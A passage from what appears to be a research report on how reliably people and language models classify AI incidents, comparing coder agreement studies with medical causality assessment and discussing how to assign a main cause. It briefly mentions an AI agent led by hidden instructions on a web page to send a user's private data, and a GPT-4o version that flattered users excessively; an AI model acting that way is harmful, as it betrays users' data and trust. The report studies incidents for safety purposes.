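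The three coders disagreed most about how to classify the harm, and Bieringer and colleagues noted that two of them had much less background in that area than the third. The coders also disagreed about whether the same problem could affect other AI systems. Two questions on the form, about the attacker's intent and the stage of the system's life cycle, resemble the MIT intent and timing labels. Because the scores cover whole incidents, they do not show how well the coders agreed on either question.

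ChatGPT did worse than people in this study. Its Jaccard index with the human coders was around 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only assist human coders. This result is hard to compare with the better results from 2026 because the models and tasks differ. The security form has fields for many details that a press report may omit, whereas GPT-5-mini chose from a fixed list after reading a short summary.

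### A study with two models as coders

Researchers have also begun to use language models as both the first and the second coder. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. Claude Opus 5.5 coded all the incidents, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a fixed 10% sample. On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across all labels combined.

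The results for separate labels are more informative. Over three runs, agreement between the two models varied by label:

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk, from 24 options | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Organisation that provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Organisation that deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |

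"Where the harm arose" is the closest of these to the MIT entity label. It has three options: the AI system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on society. The models agreed less on this three-way choice than on the 24 types of risk. They also had trouble identifying the deployer, which matters for establishing which organisation was responsible. In an example from Allmendinger and colleagues, the AI Incident Database lists hackers as deployers of a Meta system that they had exploited, but the study's definition covers organisations that use a system, not private individuals.

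Both models come from the same company and may interpret incidents similarly, so they could agree more than two unrelated coders would. The single human comparison does not resolve this, because its kappa of 0.92 is pooled across labels and the kappa for one label could be much lower.

### Two nearly perfect results

Two studies report much higher agreement between people on what caused a failure. The first, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined 156 serious outages and faults in Microsoft's service for running AI models. These are engineering failures rather than the public harms that incident databases usually collect. Each was labeled with one of four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations, or the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model.

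Two people first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To test reliability, the team had 31 incidents from across the five engineers' work independently labelled again. Kappa was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

Ranganathan and colleagues report raw agreement of about 90%, which is slightly too low for a kappa of 0.89. About 60% of all the incidents were inference engine failures and about 20% were infrastructure failures, so chance agreement would be around 42%. At that level, a kappa of 0.89 requires 29 matches out of 31, or 94%. With 28 matches, or 90%, kappa would be about 0.83, which is still high.

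The coders had good information, including internal logs and reports written after engineers had investigated each failure. When an incident had several causes, the rule was to choose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Two coders could both follow this rule and still disagree about which cause mattered most. Every option was a fault in the service or its operation, so the coders didn't have to decide whether a person or an AI system was to blame, or whether anyone meant to cause harm.

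In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Thirty-six of the cases came from public sources, and the other 14 were composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised company failures. A machine learning engineer at Meta then labelled 20 of the cases without seeing Bajaj's labels. The two agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00.

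The coders agreed on all 20 cases, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for the underlying agreement rate still extends down to about 84%. Bajaj also discloses that the second coder, an engineer, had written a related study of AI failures that Bajaj cites, so the two may well have shared ideas about how to categorize such failures.

The material may also have made agreement easier. The engineer read the incident descriptions in Bajaj's dataset rather than the original court documents or news reports. A simple program that searched the dataset's titles and descriptions for key words and phrases assigned the same class as Bajaj in 49 of the 50 cases. Bajaj had developed the word patterns on those same cases, so the result doesn't show how well the program would classify new ones, but it does suggest that the descriptions contained strong clues to the intended class.

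Both coders resolved the borderline cases in the same way. In two cases, a model had invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism fit the model drift class, but the legal consequences fit safety and compliance. Both coders classified the cases by their consequences, so they agreed on a label that describes the failure's effects rather than its cause.

### Studies that report consensus but no agreement figure

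Some large collections were double-coded, but the researchers published no measure of agreement. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant example. Two of the researchers coded 499 incidents involving AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Their guiding questions, which partly follow the MIT taxonomy, were whether the source of the harm closest to the event was mainly human or technical, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

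The two coders trained on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met regularly to resolve every disagreement. Li and colleagues report that the coders reached consensus but not how often they had disagreed beforehand, so readers cannot tell whether the discussions corrected a few slips or decided a large share of the labels. This uncertainty affects the study's main finding about causes, that most of the reported incidents arose from how people used the systems.

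Jiao and colleagues modelled their approach on this study, so their alpha of 0.67 for failure modes offers a rough indication, although the tasks were not identical. Li and colleagues' coders could record every failure mode that applied, so they didn't have to choose a single main cause, but they did have to decide when to stop adding labels.

CSET's labels also come from double coding. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that repeated work on the definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between coders but did not remove it, and attributes part of what remained to the coders' different cultural and personal experiences. It gives no agreement coefficient, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

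Researchers may be able to calculate agreement between coders from the AI Incident Database, which has separate entries for individual coders, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. The fields on the *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page include whether the technology can be linked to the harm and whether anyone developed or deployed the AI system to cause it. Researchers could match the coders' answers by incident number and measure agreement on both questions. The result would be most useful if the files preserve the coders' original answers, because peer review may have removed some disagreements.

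### Why the results differ so much

The table sets out the main results for human coders. Because the studies use different coefficients, small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | What coders labelled | What they worked from | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj | Class of failure | Descriptions in the author's dataset | 6 | Kappa 1.00 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Root cause of an outage | Internal logs and investigation reports | 4 | Kappa 0.89 |
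| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to an incident | Extracted lists of actions | 32, up to five per record | Kappa 0.76 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Details of a security incident | Incidents from existing databases | Open answers | Jaccard index 0.71 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | Public reports | At least 11 | Alpha 0.67 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | Raw public reports | Ordered scale | Weighted kappa 0.31 |

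Access to the facts seems to explain much of the variation in agreement. In the two studies with the highest agreement, someone had already worked out and written down what happened before the coders began. Coders who relied on public reports had to reconstruct events from often incomplete accounts. Jiao and colleagues' study of children's incidents reported three coefficients, and the lowest was for the worst-case flag, which applies when the facts are missing. This is only suggestive, because the flag has just two options, which tends to lower kappa.

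Many of the coders had helped write the definitions they were using. These included Bieringer and colleagues' three coders and Bajaj. Jiao and colleagues' coders belonged to the team that developed the codebook. People who have spent months discussing a category know what it is meant to exclude, even if the codebook does not say so. They are therefore likely to agree with each other more than outsiders would, who have only the written definitions. Most people who apply a published taxonomy to new incidents are outsiders.

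Having more options does not necessarily lower agreement. More options do create more boundaries to confuse, and Ranganathan and colleagues' coders had only four causes to separate. But Allmendinger and colleagues' two models agreed better on 24 types of risk than on three places where the harm could have arisen. Jiao and colleagues' human coders likewise agreed slightly better on harms (0.73) than on failure modes (0.67), although they read the same reports and had a similar number of options. That difference could be due to chance, but in both studies agreement was higher on what kind of harm had occurred than on how it came about.

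The failure-mode result is the closest available evidence from human coders on the reliability of the MIT entity and intent labels, because those coders also classified causes from public reports. Coders who did not help develop the codebook would probably have an alpha below 0.67. The MIT scheme has fewer options, but its coders still have to decide whether an AI system's error or a person's decision was the main cause, often from articles that don't discuss this.

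## Deciding whether the AI system caused the harm at all

A coder who chooses between "AI" and "human" as the cause of an incident has usually already accepted that the AI system contributed to the harm, which can be harder to establish. Suppose a man loses his savings after following a chatbot's investment advice. The chatbot caused the loss only if he would have kept the money without its advice, and he might have made the same investment anyway. This judgment is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

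The MIT scheme has no label for harm that an AI system did not cause, but CSET's coders have to decide directly whether the system caused the harm. The agreement studies of AI incidents did not measure this judgment separately. The best evidence on how well people make such judgments comes from medicine, where doctors have tested each other on drug reactions and hospital injuries for decades.

### CSET's question about the link

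CSET's coders decide whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the adverse outcome. The AI Incident Database page for one of the coders defines three answers:

| Answer | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Yes | The technology played a part, the coder can trace a direct link from its behaviour to what happened, and the harm "may not have occurred" if it had behaved differently |
| No | The coder cannot link the technology's behaviour to the harm |
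| Maybe | The link is unclear |

The wording "may not have occurred" is easy to satisfy. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, co-written by one of the CSET taxonomy's designers, requires that the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour. Two coders could agree that the man in the example had a 30% chance of keeping his savings without the chatbot, yet still answer differently. One could answer "yes" because the loss might not have happened without it, and the other "maybe" because the loss probably would have happened anyway.

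The definition also doesn't specify what the coder should compare the actual event with. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who steps out suddenly. The harm might not have occurred if the car had braked earlier, which supports "yes". But a human driver might have hit the pedestrian too, so a coder who wants to know whether automation made the accident more likely could reasonably answer "no", although CSET's wording refers only to the technology behaving differently.

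Other fields on the same page have rules about evidence. Coders may record discrimination only if the evidence is clear, and not "based on expectation alone". They may record that a system used a type of data the article does not mention if that data probably contributed to the harm. The definition of the causal link has no such rule, so coders must decide for themselves whether a plaintiff's allegation is enough for a "yes".

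### What press reports leave out

For some incidents, coders can tell from a few news articles whether the AI system caused the harm. Police would not have gone to Kenwood High School that evening without the false alert, and coders can see that without reading the detector's source code. The causal link is harder to judge when the harm depends on what a person would have done without the system.

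*Lessons for Editors* describes an incident in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. A coder deciding whether the recommendations harmed a particular viewer would need to know what that viewer would otherwise have watched and believed. YouTube's records of what the viewer saw could not show this. An experiment on many users might estimate the average effect without showing whether any particular user was harmed.

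*Lessons for Editors* distinguishes information that is unavailable to outsiders from information that nobody can obtain. Mandatory reporting would help with information that companies hold, but not when a system kept no adequate logs, when someone destroyed the logs, or when the missing fact is what would have happened otherwise.

Much useful information exists but stays inside companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, the cause might be a web page with hidden instructions, a careless request from the user, or a fault in the software that connects the agent to its tools. Investigators could tell these apart with the agent's activity log, the text in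 which it reasoned about the task, and documentation of the system and its tools. Public databases usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the material is often sensitive.

Even full access to an AI system may not be enough to determine whether it caused a harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company could say only that several changes to training "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI was trying to explain the model's behaviour, not link it to a harm, but a coder with three newspaper articles is much less equipped to do either.

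An entry can also be based on a lawsuit in which the main dispute is whether the system caused the injury. A coder who answers "yes" may just be repeating the plaintiff's claim.

### How doctors judge whether a drug caused a reaction

Specialists in drug safety face the same problem when a patient takes a medicine and then falls ill. The cause may be the medicine, the illness being treated, another medicine or chance. The simplest method is unaided expert judgment, which researchers call global introspection. An expert reads the case, weighs all the evidence together and estimates how likely it is that the medicine was the cause.

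In *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007) had experts give a probability between 0 and 1, then sorted the answers into seven levels. A probability of 0.45 counted as "doubtful" and 0.46 as "indeterminate", so experts with almost identical views could get different labels. Real disagreements are usually larger than that. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo and colleagues (1981) had two physicians and four pharmacists independently judge 63 suspected reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Agreement ranged from 38% to 63%, and kappa from 0.21 to 0.40.

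Naranjo and colleagues replaced the overall impression with ten questions worth fixed numbers of points. An answer of "don't know" scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
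| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
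| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Suppose a child develops a rash after starting an antibiotic known to cause rashes, and the rash fades when the child stops taking it. That gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. If the assessor thinks a virus could explain the rash, the total falls to 3, or "possible". If the assessor rules out other causes, it rises to 6, or "probable". The scale sets how many points each answer gets, but the assessor still has to make the counterfactual judgment about other causes.

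When the same six people applied the score to the same 63 cases, kappa rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. Later users agreed less. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011), seven investigators scored 40 suspected reactions that had sent children to hospital, and kappa was 0.45. The type of evidence may explain part of the difference. Naranjo and colleagues had tested their score on published case reports, whereas Gallagher and colleagues used raw clinical data and found that many answers were "unknown". Those answers score zero, which lowered the totals. For example, repeated fevers with low white blood cell counts during chemotherapy did not reach "definite", even though every investigator thought the drugs had definitely caused them.

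Gallagher and colleagues therefore designed the Liverpool tool, a flowchart in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. They dropped the question about placebos, which doctors rarely give outside trials, and let assessors answer "unsure" about other causes. On the original 40 cases the new tool reached a kappa of 0.48, barely better than the Naranjo score. The seven investigators had labelled 8 of 280 assessments (3%) "definite" with the Naranjo score, but they labelled 125 (45%) "definite" with the Liverpool tool. The same people assessed the same cases with nearly the same level of agreement, so two sets of rules can have similar kappas and still produce very different shares of "definite" verdicts.

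On 40 new cases, kappa was 0.60 for the Liverpool tool and 0.44 for the Naranjo score. The seven investigators had designed the Liverpool tool themselves, so an outside test was more informative. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared the tool with the World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system, using four experienced assessors in Cape Town.

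The WHO-UMC system relies on assessors' judgment, with deliberately loose published guidance. Assessors consider matters such as timing, other explanations and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. They then choose "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely" or one of two categories for cases they cannot yet assess or can never assess. Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned two of the four assessors to each method for each of 48 cases, so that nobody judged the same case twice.

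Pairs of assessors agreed more often with the looser WHO-UMC system, choosing the same category in 34 of 48 cases (kappa 0.61), than with the Liverpool tool, where they did so in 22 of 48 (kappa 0.27). Much of the disagreement with the Liverpool flowchart came from its question about other causes. The physician and the clinical pharmacologist were more likely than the two pharmacists to rate the chance of another cause as low (odds ratio about 5). With either method, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

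The highest recent figure is a kappa of 0.76, reported by Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*. Three experts used the WHO-UMC system to judge 337 drug and adverse event pairs from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. They had missed a target of 0.50 on a set of practice cases, then discussed their differences before trying again. The task was also easier in one respect, because each report listed several drugs and the experts judged 61% of the pairs "unlikely".

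| Method | Who judged | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | Naranjo and colleagues' six assessors | 63 suspected reactions | 0.21–0.40 |
| Naranjo score | The same six | The same 63 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Naranjo score | Gallagher and colleagues' seven investigators | Two sets of 40 | 0.45 and 0.44 |
| Liverpool tool | The same seven, who designed it | The same two sets | 0.48 and 0.60 |
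| Liverpool tool | Mouton and colleagues' four assessors | 48 | 0.27 |
| WHO-UMC system | The same four | The same 48 | 0.61 |
| WHO-UMC system | Ha and colleagues' three experts | 337 drug–event pairs | 0.76 |

Agreement was usually better on the extreme categories than on the middle ones. In Cape Town, assessors using the WHO-UMC system agreed on every "definite" case but on only about half of the "probable" ones. Ha and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best performers, matched the experts well on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely" but poorly on "possible". CSET's "maybe" covers the same kind of case, so coders are likely to disagree most about when to use it.

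### Whether medical care caused an injury

To estimate how often hospitals harm patients, researchers ask doctors to review medical records for adverse events. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defined these as injuries caused by medical management rather than by the patient's illness. The distinction is difficult because, as *Design of a retrospective patient record study* points out, hospital patients are usually already ill, whereas people injured at work or on the road are usually healthy beforehand.

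*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio et al., 1996) reports the largest test of agreement, which covered 7,533 pairs of reviews. In it, 127 physicians independently reviewed records from 51 hospitals in New York State, using guidelines but no scoring formula. Both physicians found an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by care, in 10% of cases (757). They disagreed completely about whether one had occurred more often, in 13% of cases (971).

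Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for harm attributed to a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. An infected wound is visible, and its connection to the operation is fairly direct. A physician who blames a missed diagnosis has to imagine the treatment the patient never received and its likely result. Many AI incidents require the same kind of judgment, such as when a weapons detector misses a gun or a moderation system leaves a threat online. CSET's coders would probably agree less about those failures than about a robot that strikes a worker.

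Individual physicians also differed greatly in how readily they blamed medical care. After Localio and colleagues adjusted for differences in the cases, the share of cases in which a physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 10% to 44%. A hospital's apparent injury rate could therefore change fourfold depending on who reviewed the cases.

Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, had three sets of reviewers independently examine the same 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Kappa between the sets was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events, but only 0.19 to 0.23 for adverse events due to negligence. To find negligence, reviewers had to decide both whether care caused the injury and whether that care fell below an acceptable standard, and they could disagree on either.

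Some studies have found better agreement. *Estimating the incidence of adverse events in Portuguese hospitals* reported a kappa of 0.78 for adverse events, though with few reviewers and cases. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a doctor's or nurse's first reading matched a second reading in 30 of 35 records, for a kappa of 0.59. Doctors can therefore reach fair or good agreement on whether care did harm, but the New York study shows that they don't always do so, even with full medical records.

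### Whether better care would have prevented it

A surgeon can cause an injury that no surgeon could have avoided, so reviewers judge separately whether different care would have prevented the harm. They generally find this harder than judging whether the care caused it.

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a Dutch hospital committee review the records of 50 deceased patients again, without access to its original conclusions. The committee found adverse events in 25 cases the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common (kappa 0.64). Kappa for whether the events were potentially preventable was 0.32, and fell to 0.03 when a different doctor presented the record the second time, although that comparison involved very few cases. When the same doctor presented the record both times, Klein and colleagues report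 a kappa of 0.64 for preventability and agreement of 57%. At least one of these two figures must be wrong, because kappa can never be higher than the agreement rate.

The committee judged 17 adverse events potentially preventable in the first round and 11 in the second. Ten were on both lists and 18 were on at least one, so a hospital could report as few as 10 or as many as 18 such events among the same 50 deaths, depending on how it used the two rounds.

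Reviewers agree more when there is an accepted standard to compare the care with. Bracken, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, had six reviewers judge whether doctors could have avoided 50 drug reactions in children, and the overall kappa was 0.31. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 80% of the time on the nine cancer cases but only 59% of the time on the six heart cases. Bracken and colleagues suggest that the detailed treatment protocols in cancer care made the difference, though both subgroups were small. Other studies found higher agreement on preventability. Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, report a kappa of 0.58 among three doctors who looked for preventable events in 50 Dutch patients' records, and the Portuguese study reached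 the same figure.

CSET's definition of "yes" requires judgments similar to these two medical ones. The coder must link the technology's behaviour to the harm, as in identifying an adverse event, and must also think that different behaviour might have prevented the harm, as in judging preventability. Few AI products have a standard for what the system should have done, comparable to a cancer protocol.

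### How the estimated number of deaths moved

Around 2000, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 of the country's hospital patients each year, extrapolating from record reviews in New York, Utah and Colorado. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a critique of the estimate, found good support for the rate of adverse events, which was about 3% to 4% of admissions. It found much less support for the number of preventable deaths, because the original studies had neither defined preventable events nor formally tested whether reviewers agreed on them.

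Such estimates vary partly because researchers must choose how confident a reviewer has to be that care caused an injury. Most of the eight hospital studies in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* had reviewers rate this on a six-point scale. Two studies counted an injury as an adverse event if it scored at least 2, and four required at least 4. On the usual version of this scale, a 2 means slight to modest evidence and a 4 means just better than an even chance, so the two studies with the lower threshold included many injuries that their own reviewers thought care had probably not caused.

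Researchers must also choose how many reviewers have to agree. In Localio and colleagues' data, the adverse event rate would be 10% if both physicians had to agree. It would be at least 23% if either physician's judgment were enough, since that would add the cases of complete disagreement. Thomas and colleagues likewise found that rates of adverse events and negligence varied substantially with how much agreement and confidence they required from reviewers, and they concluded that the Institute of Medicine's figures were highly sensitive to both.

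According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer used 14 internists and 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reported that reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, but only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. Moving the threshold from "possibly" to "probably" reduced the share of deaths counted as preventable by almost three quarters.

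Hayward and Hofer then considered how long the patients would have lived with better care. Many had been close to death, so better care might have let them leave hospital alive without giving them much longer to live. After adjusting for this and for the uneven spread of reviewers' ratings, they estimated that only 0.5% would have lived another three months in good cognitive health. California Healthline gives their national estimate as 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

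One critic of the study, writing in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001), argued that most physicians by then resented the Institute of Medicine's numbers, and that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to show that things were less bad. He offered no direct evidence of this. He also noted that the 6% figure was close to the 8% from the earlier New York study. The two sides disagreed more about which deaths should count than about what reviewers had seen in the records.

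The estimates, which range from 22.7% to 0.5%, all describe the same set of deaths but measure different things, so no single one is the correct figure. CSET's "may not have occurred" is closest to the loosest standard, "at least possibly preventable". Reading a count of CSET's "yes" answers as the number of harms that AI systems definitely caused would be the same mistake as reading 22.7% as the share of patients killed by poor care.

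### The effect of knowing the outcome

Coders and medical reviewers both know the outcome before they judge what caused it. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested how much this knowledge affects reviewers' judgments in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 real cases in which patients had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only the outcome, from temporary to permanent injury or the reverse. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care in one version of each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

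The care was identical in both versions of each case, but in 15 of the 21 pairs the anaesthesiologists judged it more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28.

The experiment measured judgments of quality, not causation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to CSET's question. It is still directly relevant to any label that depends on whether someone was careless. If police had shot the student at Kenwood High School, the false alert and the missed cancellation would have been the same, but a coder might well have found the school's procedure more blameworthy. This kind of error can also raise agreement among coders, because they all read about the same outcome and it biases them in the same direction.

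The problem is worse for AI incidents because the AI Incident Database contains only harm and near misses. Its coders rarely see the many occasions when the same system behaved the same way and nothing went wrong, which would help them judge whether that behaviour was enough to cause harm. Hospital researchers often draw a random sample of records, so their reviewers also see many patients whose treatment went well.

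### How far the comparison with medicine holds

People who code AI incidents make the same basic judgment as doctors deciding whether a drug harmed a patient. Both start from a bad outcome, consider several possible causes and imagine what would have happened without one of them. People harmed after using an AI system may already have been at risk. If someone in a mental health crisis harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot, the coder has to separate the chatbot's influence from the crisis, much as a doctor separates a drug's effects from the disease.

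Coders of AI incidents, however, work from articles written after the incident, usually because someone already blamed the AI system, whereas medical reviewers have timed notes, test results and lists of medicines, written by people who were treating the patient and mostly before anyone suspected an error. Medical reviewers also know from trials and earlier reports which reactions a drug can cause. Coders have no comparable record of how often users of a chatbot released a few months ago come to harm, or how often similar people do without it.

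Ha and colleagues used a type of report that is perhaps the nearest medical equivalent of an AI incident entry, because such reports reach the regulator from outside and often lack clinical detail. The three experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76, but the reports they judged were unusually complete. The study admitted only reports that gave start and end dates for every drug, among other conditions. In 2024 the regulator received 6,228 reports with evidence that a reaction had returned when the patient took the drug again, which is the strongest kind of evidence about a single case. Only 30 of them met the study's conditions. People who code AI incidents cannot be so selective if they want to label a whole database.

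AI investigators may have one advantage over doctors, who often cannot give a patient the suspected drug again because it might be dangerous. A developer can run a saved model on the same input many times, changing one thing at a time. This could show whether a different instruction or an extra safeguard would have prevented a harmful answer. It requires the original version of the model and the full conversation, both of which Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for investigators. Rerunning the model would still not show what the user would have done after a different answer.

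Some AI incidents are also much easier to judge than most medical cases. If someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and shares it, the picture is the harm, and coders are unlikely to disagree about whether the system's output was involved. Agreement on CSET's question could therefore be high in a database full of deepfakes and low among incidents involving recommendations, advice or missed warnings, and a single kappa for a whole database would depend heavily on its mix of incidents. Even a coder who is confident that the system was involved in the deepfake still has to decide whether to name the AI system or the person who chose to make the picture as the cause.

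## Choosing one main cause: human, AI or other

The MIT definitions support both "human" and "AI" as the cause in the deepfake case, because the person asked for the picture and the system made it, but the coder may choose only one.

Most incidents are chains of events in which each step depends on earlier ones. To assign the entity label, a coder has to decide where the chain begins and ends, which steps contributed to the harm, which of those was the main cause, and whether a person or an AI system was responsible for it. Two coders can disagree on any of these decisions. Sidhu and colleagues list the first, where a single AI incident begins and ends, among the field's open questions.

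Some incidents have very long chains of causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae used official investigation reports, which are unusual for an AI incident, and identified 24 technical, organisational and cultural sources of risk. The MIT scheme gives the same crash one entity label.

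### Three rules for picking a cause

At Kenwood High School, the detector raised a false alarm, and district security staff cancelled it. The principal did not know they had cancelled it and passed the alert on, and police handcuffed the student.

A coder could choose among these steps by taking the nearest cause, meaning the last contributing step before the harm. Here that is the officers' decision to use handcuffs or, if the coder thinks the police were only acting on what they had been told, the principal's decision to pass on the alert. Both give the label "human". The same rule would often give "AI" for incidents involving AI agents. Ezell and colleagues place the agent's own error closest to the harm in such incidents, although they trace that error back to the system's design and the conditions it was working in. The rule therefore mostly records who acted last, which depends on whether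 a system gives advice or acts by itself.

A coder could instead choose the cause that someone could most easily have prevented. The district could have made sure that a cancellation reached everyone who had seen the alert, or sent alerts only to its security team, as Charles County does. Either would have been easier than building a detector that never misreads an object, so the label is again "human". But how easy a cause is to prevent depends on a person's role. An engineer at Omnilert can improve the detector but cannot rewrite a school's procedures. The rule also heavily favours "human", because people design, buy and supervise every AI system, so a coder can nearly always find a human decision that could have gone differently.

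Coders can also choose whichever cause the report stresses. Of the three rules, this is the closest to the wording on the AI Incident Database page, where the question is which entity is "presented as the main cause". A coder who read the Guardian's account would choose "AI", while one who read The Banner's could choose "human" or "other". The result depends on which articles an editor has attached to the entry, and Richards and colleagues found that entries had from 1 to 58 articles.

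| Rule | Cause chosen in the Kenwood case | Entity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cause | The principal passed on a cancelled alert, or the police used handcuffs | Human | Post-deployment |
| Most easily prevented | The district had no reliable way to spread a cancellation | Human | Pre-deployment, if the gap dates from before the cameras went live |
| Stressed by the report (the Guardian) | The detector raised a false alarm | AI | Post-deployment |
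| Stressed by the report (The Banner) | The cancellation did not reach the principal | Human or other | Post-deployment |

The first two rules give the same entity label for different reasons. One coder means the principal and the other means the people who designed the procedure, but an agreement statistic would count their labels as a match.

Coders probably agree most when they adopt the cause given in the report, because they can point to a sentence. In Bajaj's study, both coders thought that an error by a Waymo self-driving car in difficult lighting was on the border between two classes, but they chose the same class because the description named a gap in the test data as the cause. This approach leaves the causal judgment to whoever wrote the report, however. For most AI incidents that is a journalist, and Richards and colleagues cite several critics who find that media reports lack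 the technical detail needed to explain a failure.

Slattery and colleagues used a different rule when they coded the risks in the repository. They chose "other" if a risk fitted more than one level of a label. A coder who did the same for Kenwood would choose "other" as the entity, whichever newspaper they had read, as long as the report mentioned both the false alarm and the failed cancellation.

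### Why the definitions overlap

Suppose a company trains a hiring system on past decisions that favoured men, and the system gives women lower scores. The choice of data matches one of the MIT examples of a human cause, and the biased scores count as an AI cause. Both labels are accurate because they describe consecutive steps in the same incident.

The overlap between human and AI causes extends beyond training data. An AI system's behaviour comes from how people built it, what they trained it on and what they told it to do, so almost every AI action has a human action behind it. The definitions give no rule for how far back a coder should trace the cause. Other parts of the taxonomy show the same uncertainty. Its example of an unintentional risk is an AI system that develops biases because of incomplete training data. That sounds like an AI cause, but it describes nearly the same events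 as the human example. The category for AI systems that pursue their own goals also mentions that people may have introduced the behaviour during design.

The published counts suggest that the division between human and AI causes can change substantially. An earlier, undated version of the AI Incident Database page listed 869 incidents, with 375 (43%) labelled "human" and 490 (56%) labelled "AI". The current page lists 988, with 281 (28%) labelled "human" and 699 (71%) labelled "AI". At least 94 incidents must have lost the "human" label. A shift from misuse to accidents cannot explain this, because the number of incidents classified under malicious actors and misuse rose from 157 to 283. The most likely explanation is that a language model relabelled old incidents and separated human from AI causes differently.

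The counts for intent also point to misuse cases. The current page has 416 intentional incidents but only 289 whose entity is "human" or "other", so at least 127 must be both "AI" and "intentional". The earlier counts could have been true without any such incidents. Some of the 127 are probably deepfakes and scams, in which a person had the intention and an AI system produced the output.

### When the cause arose

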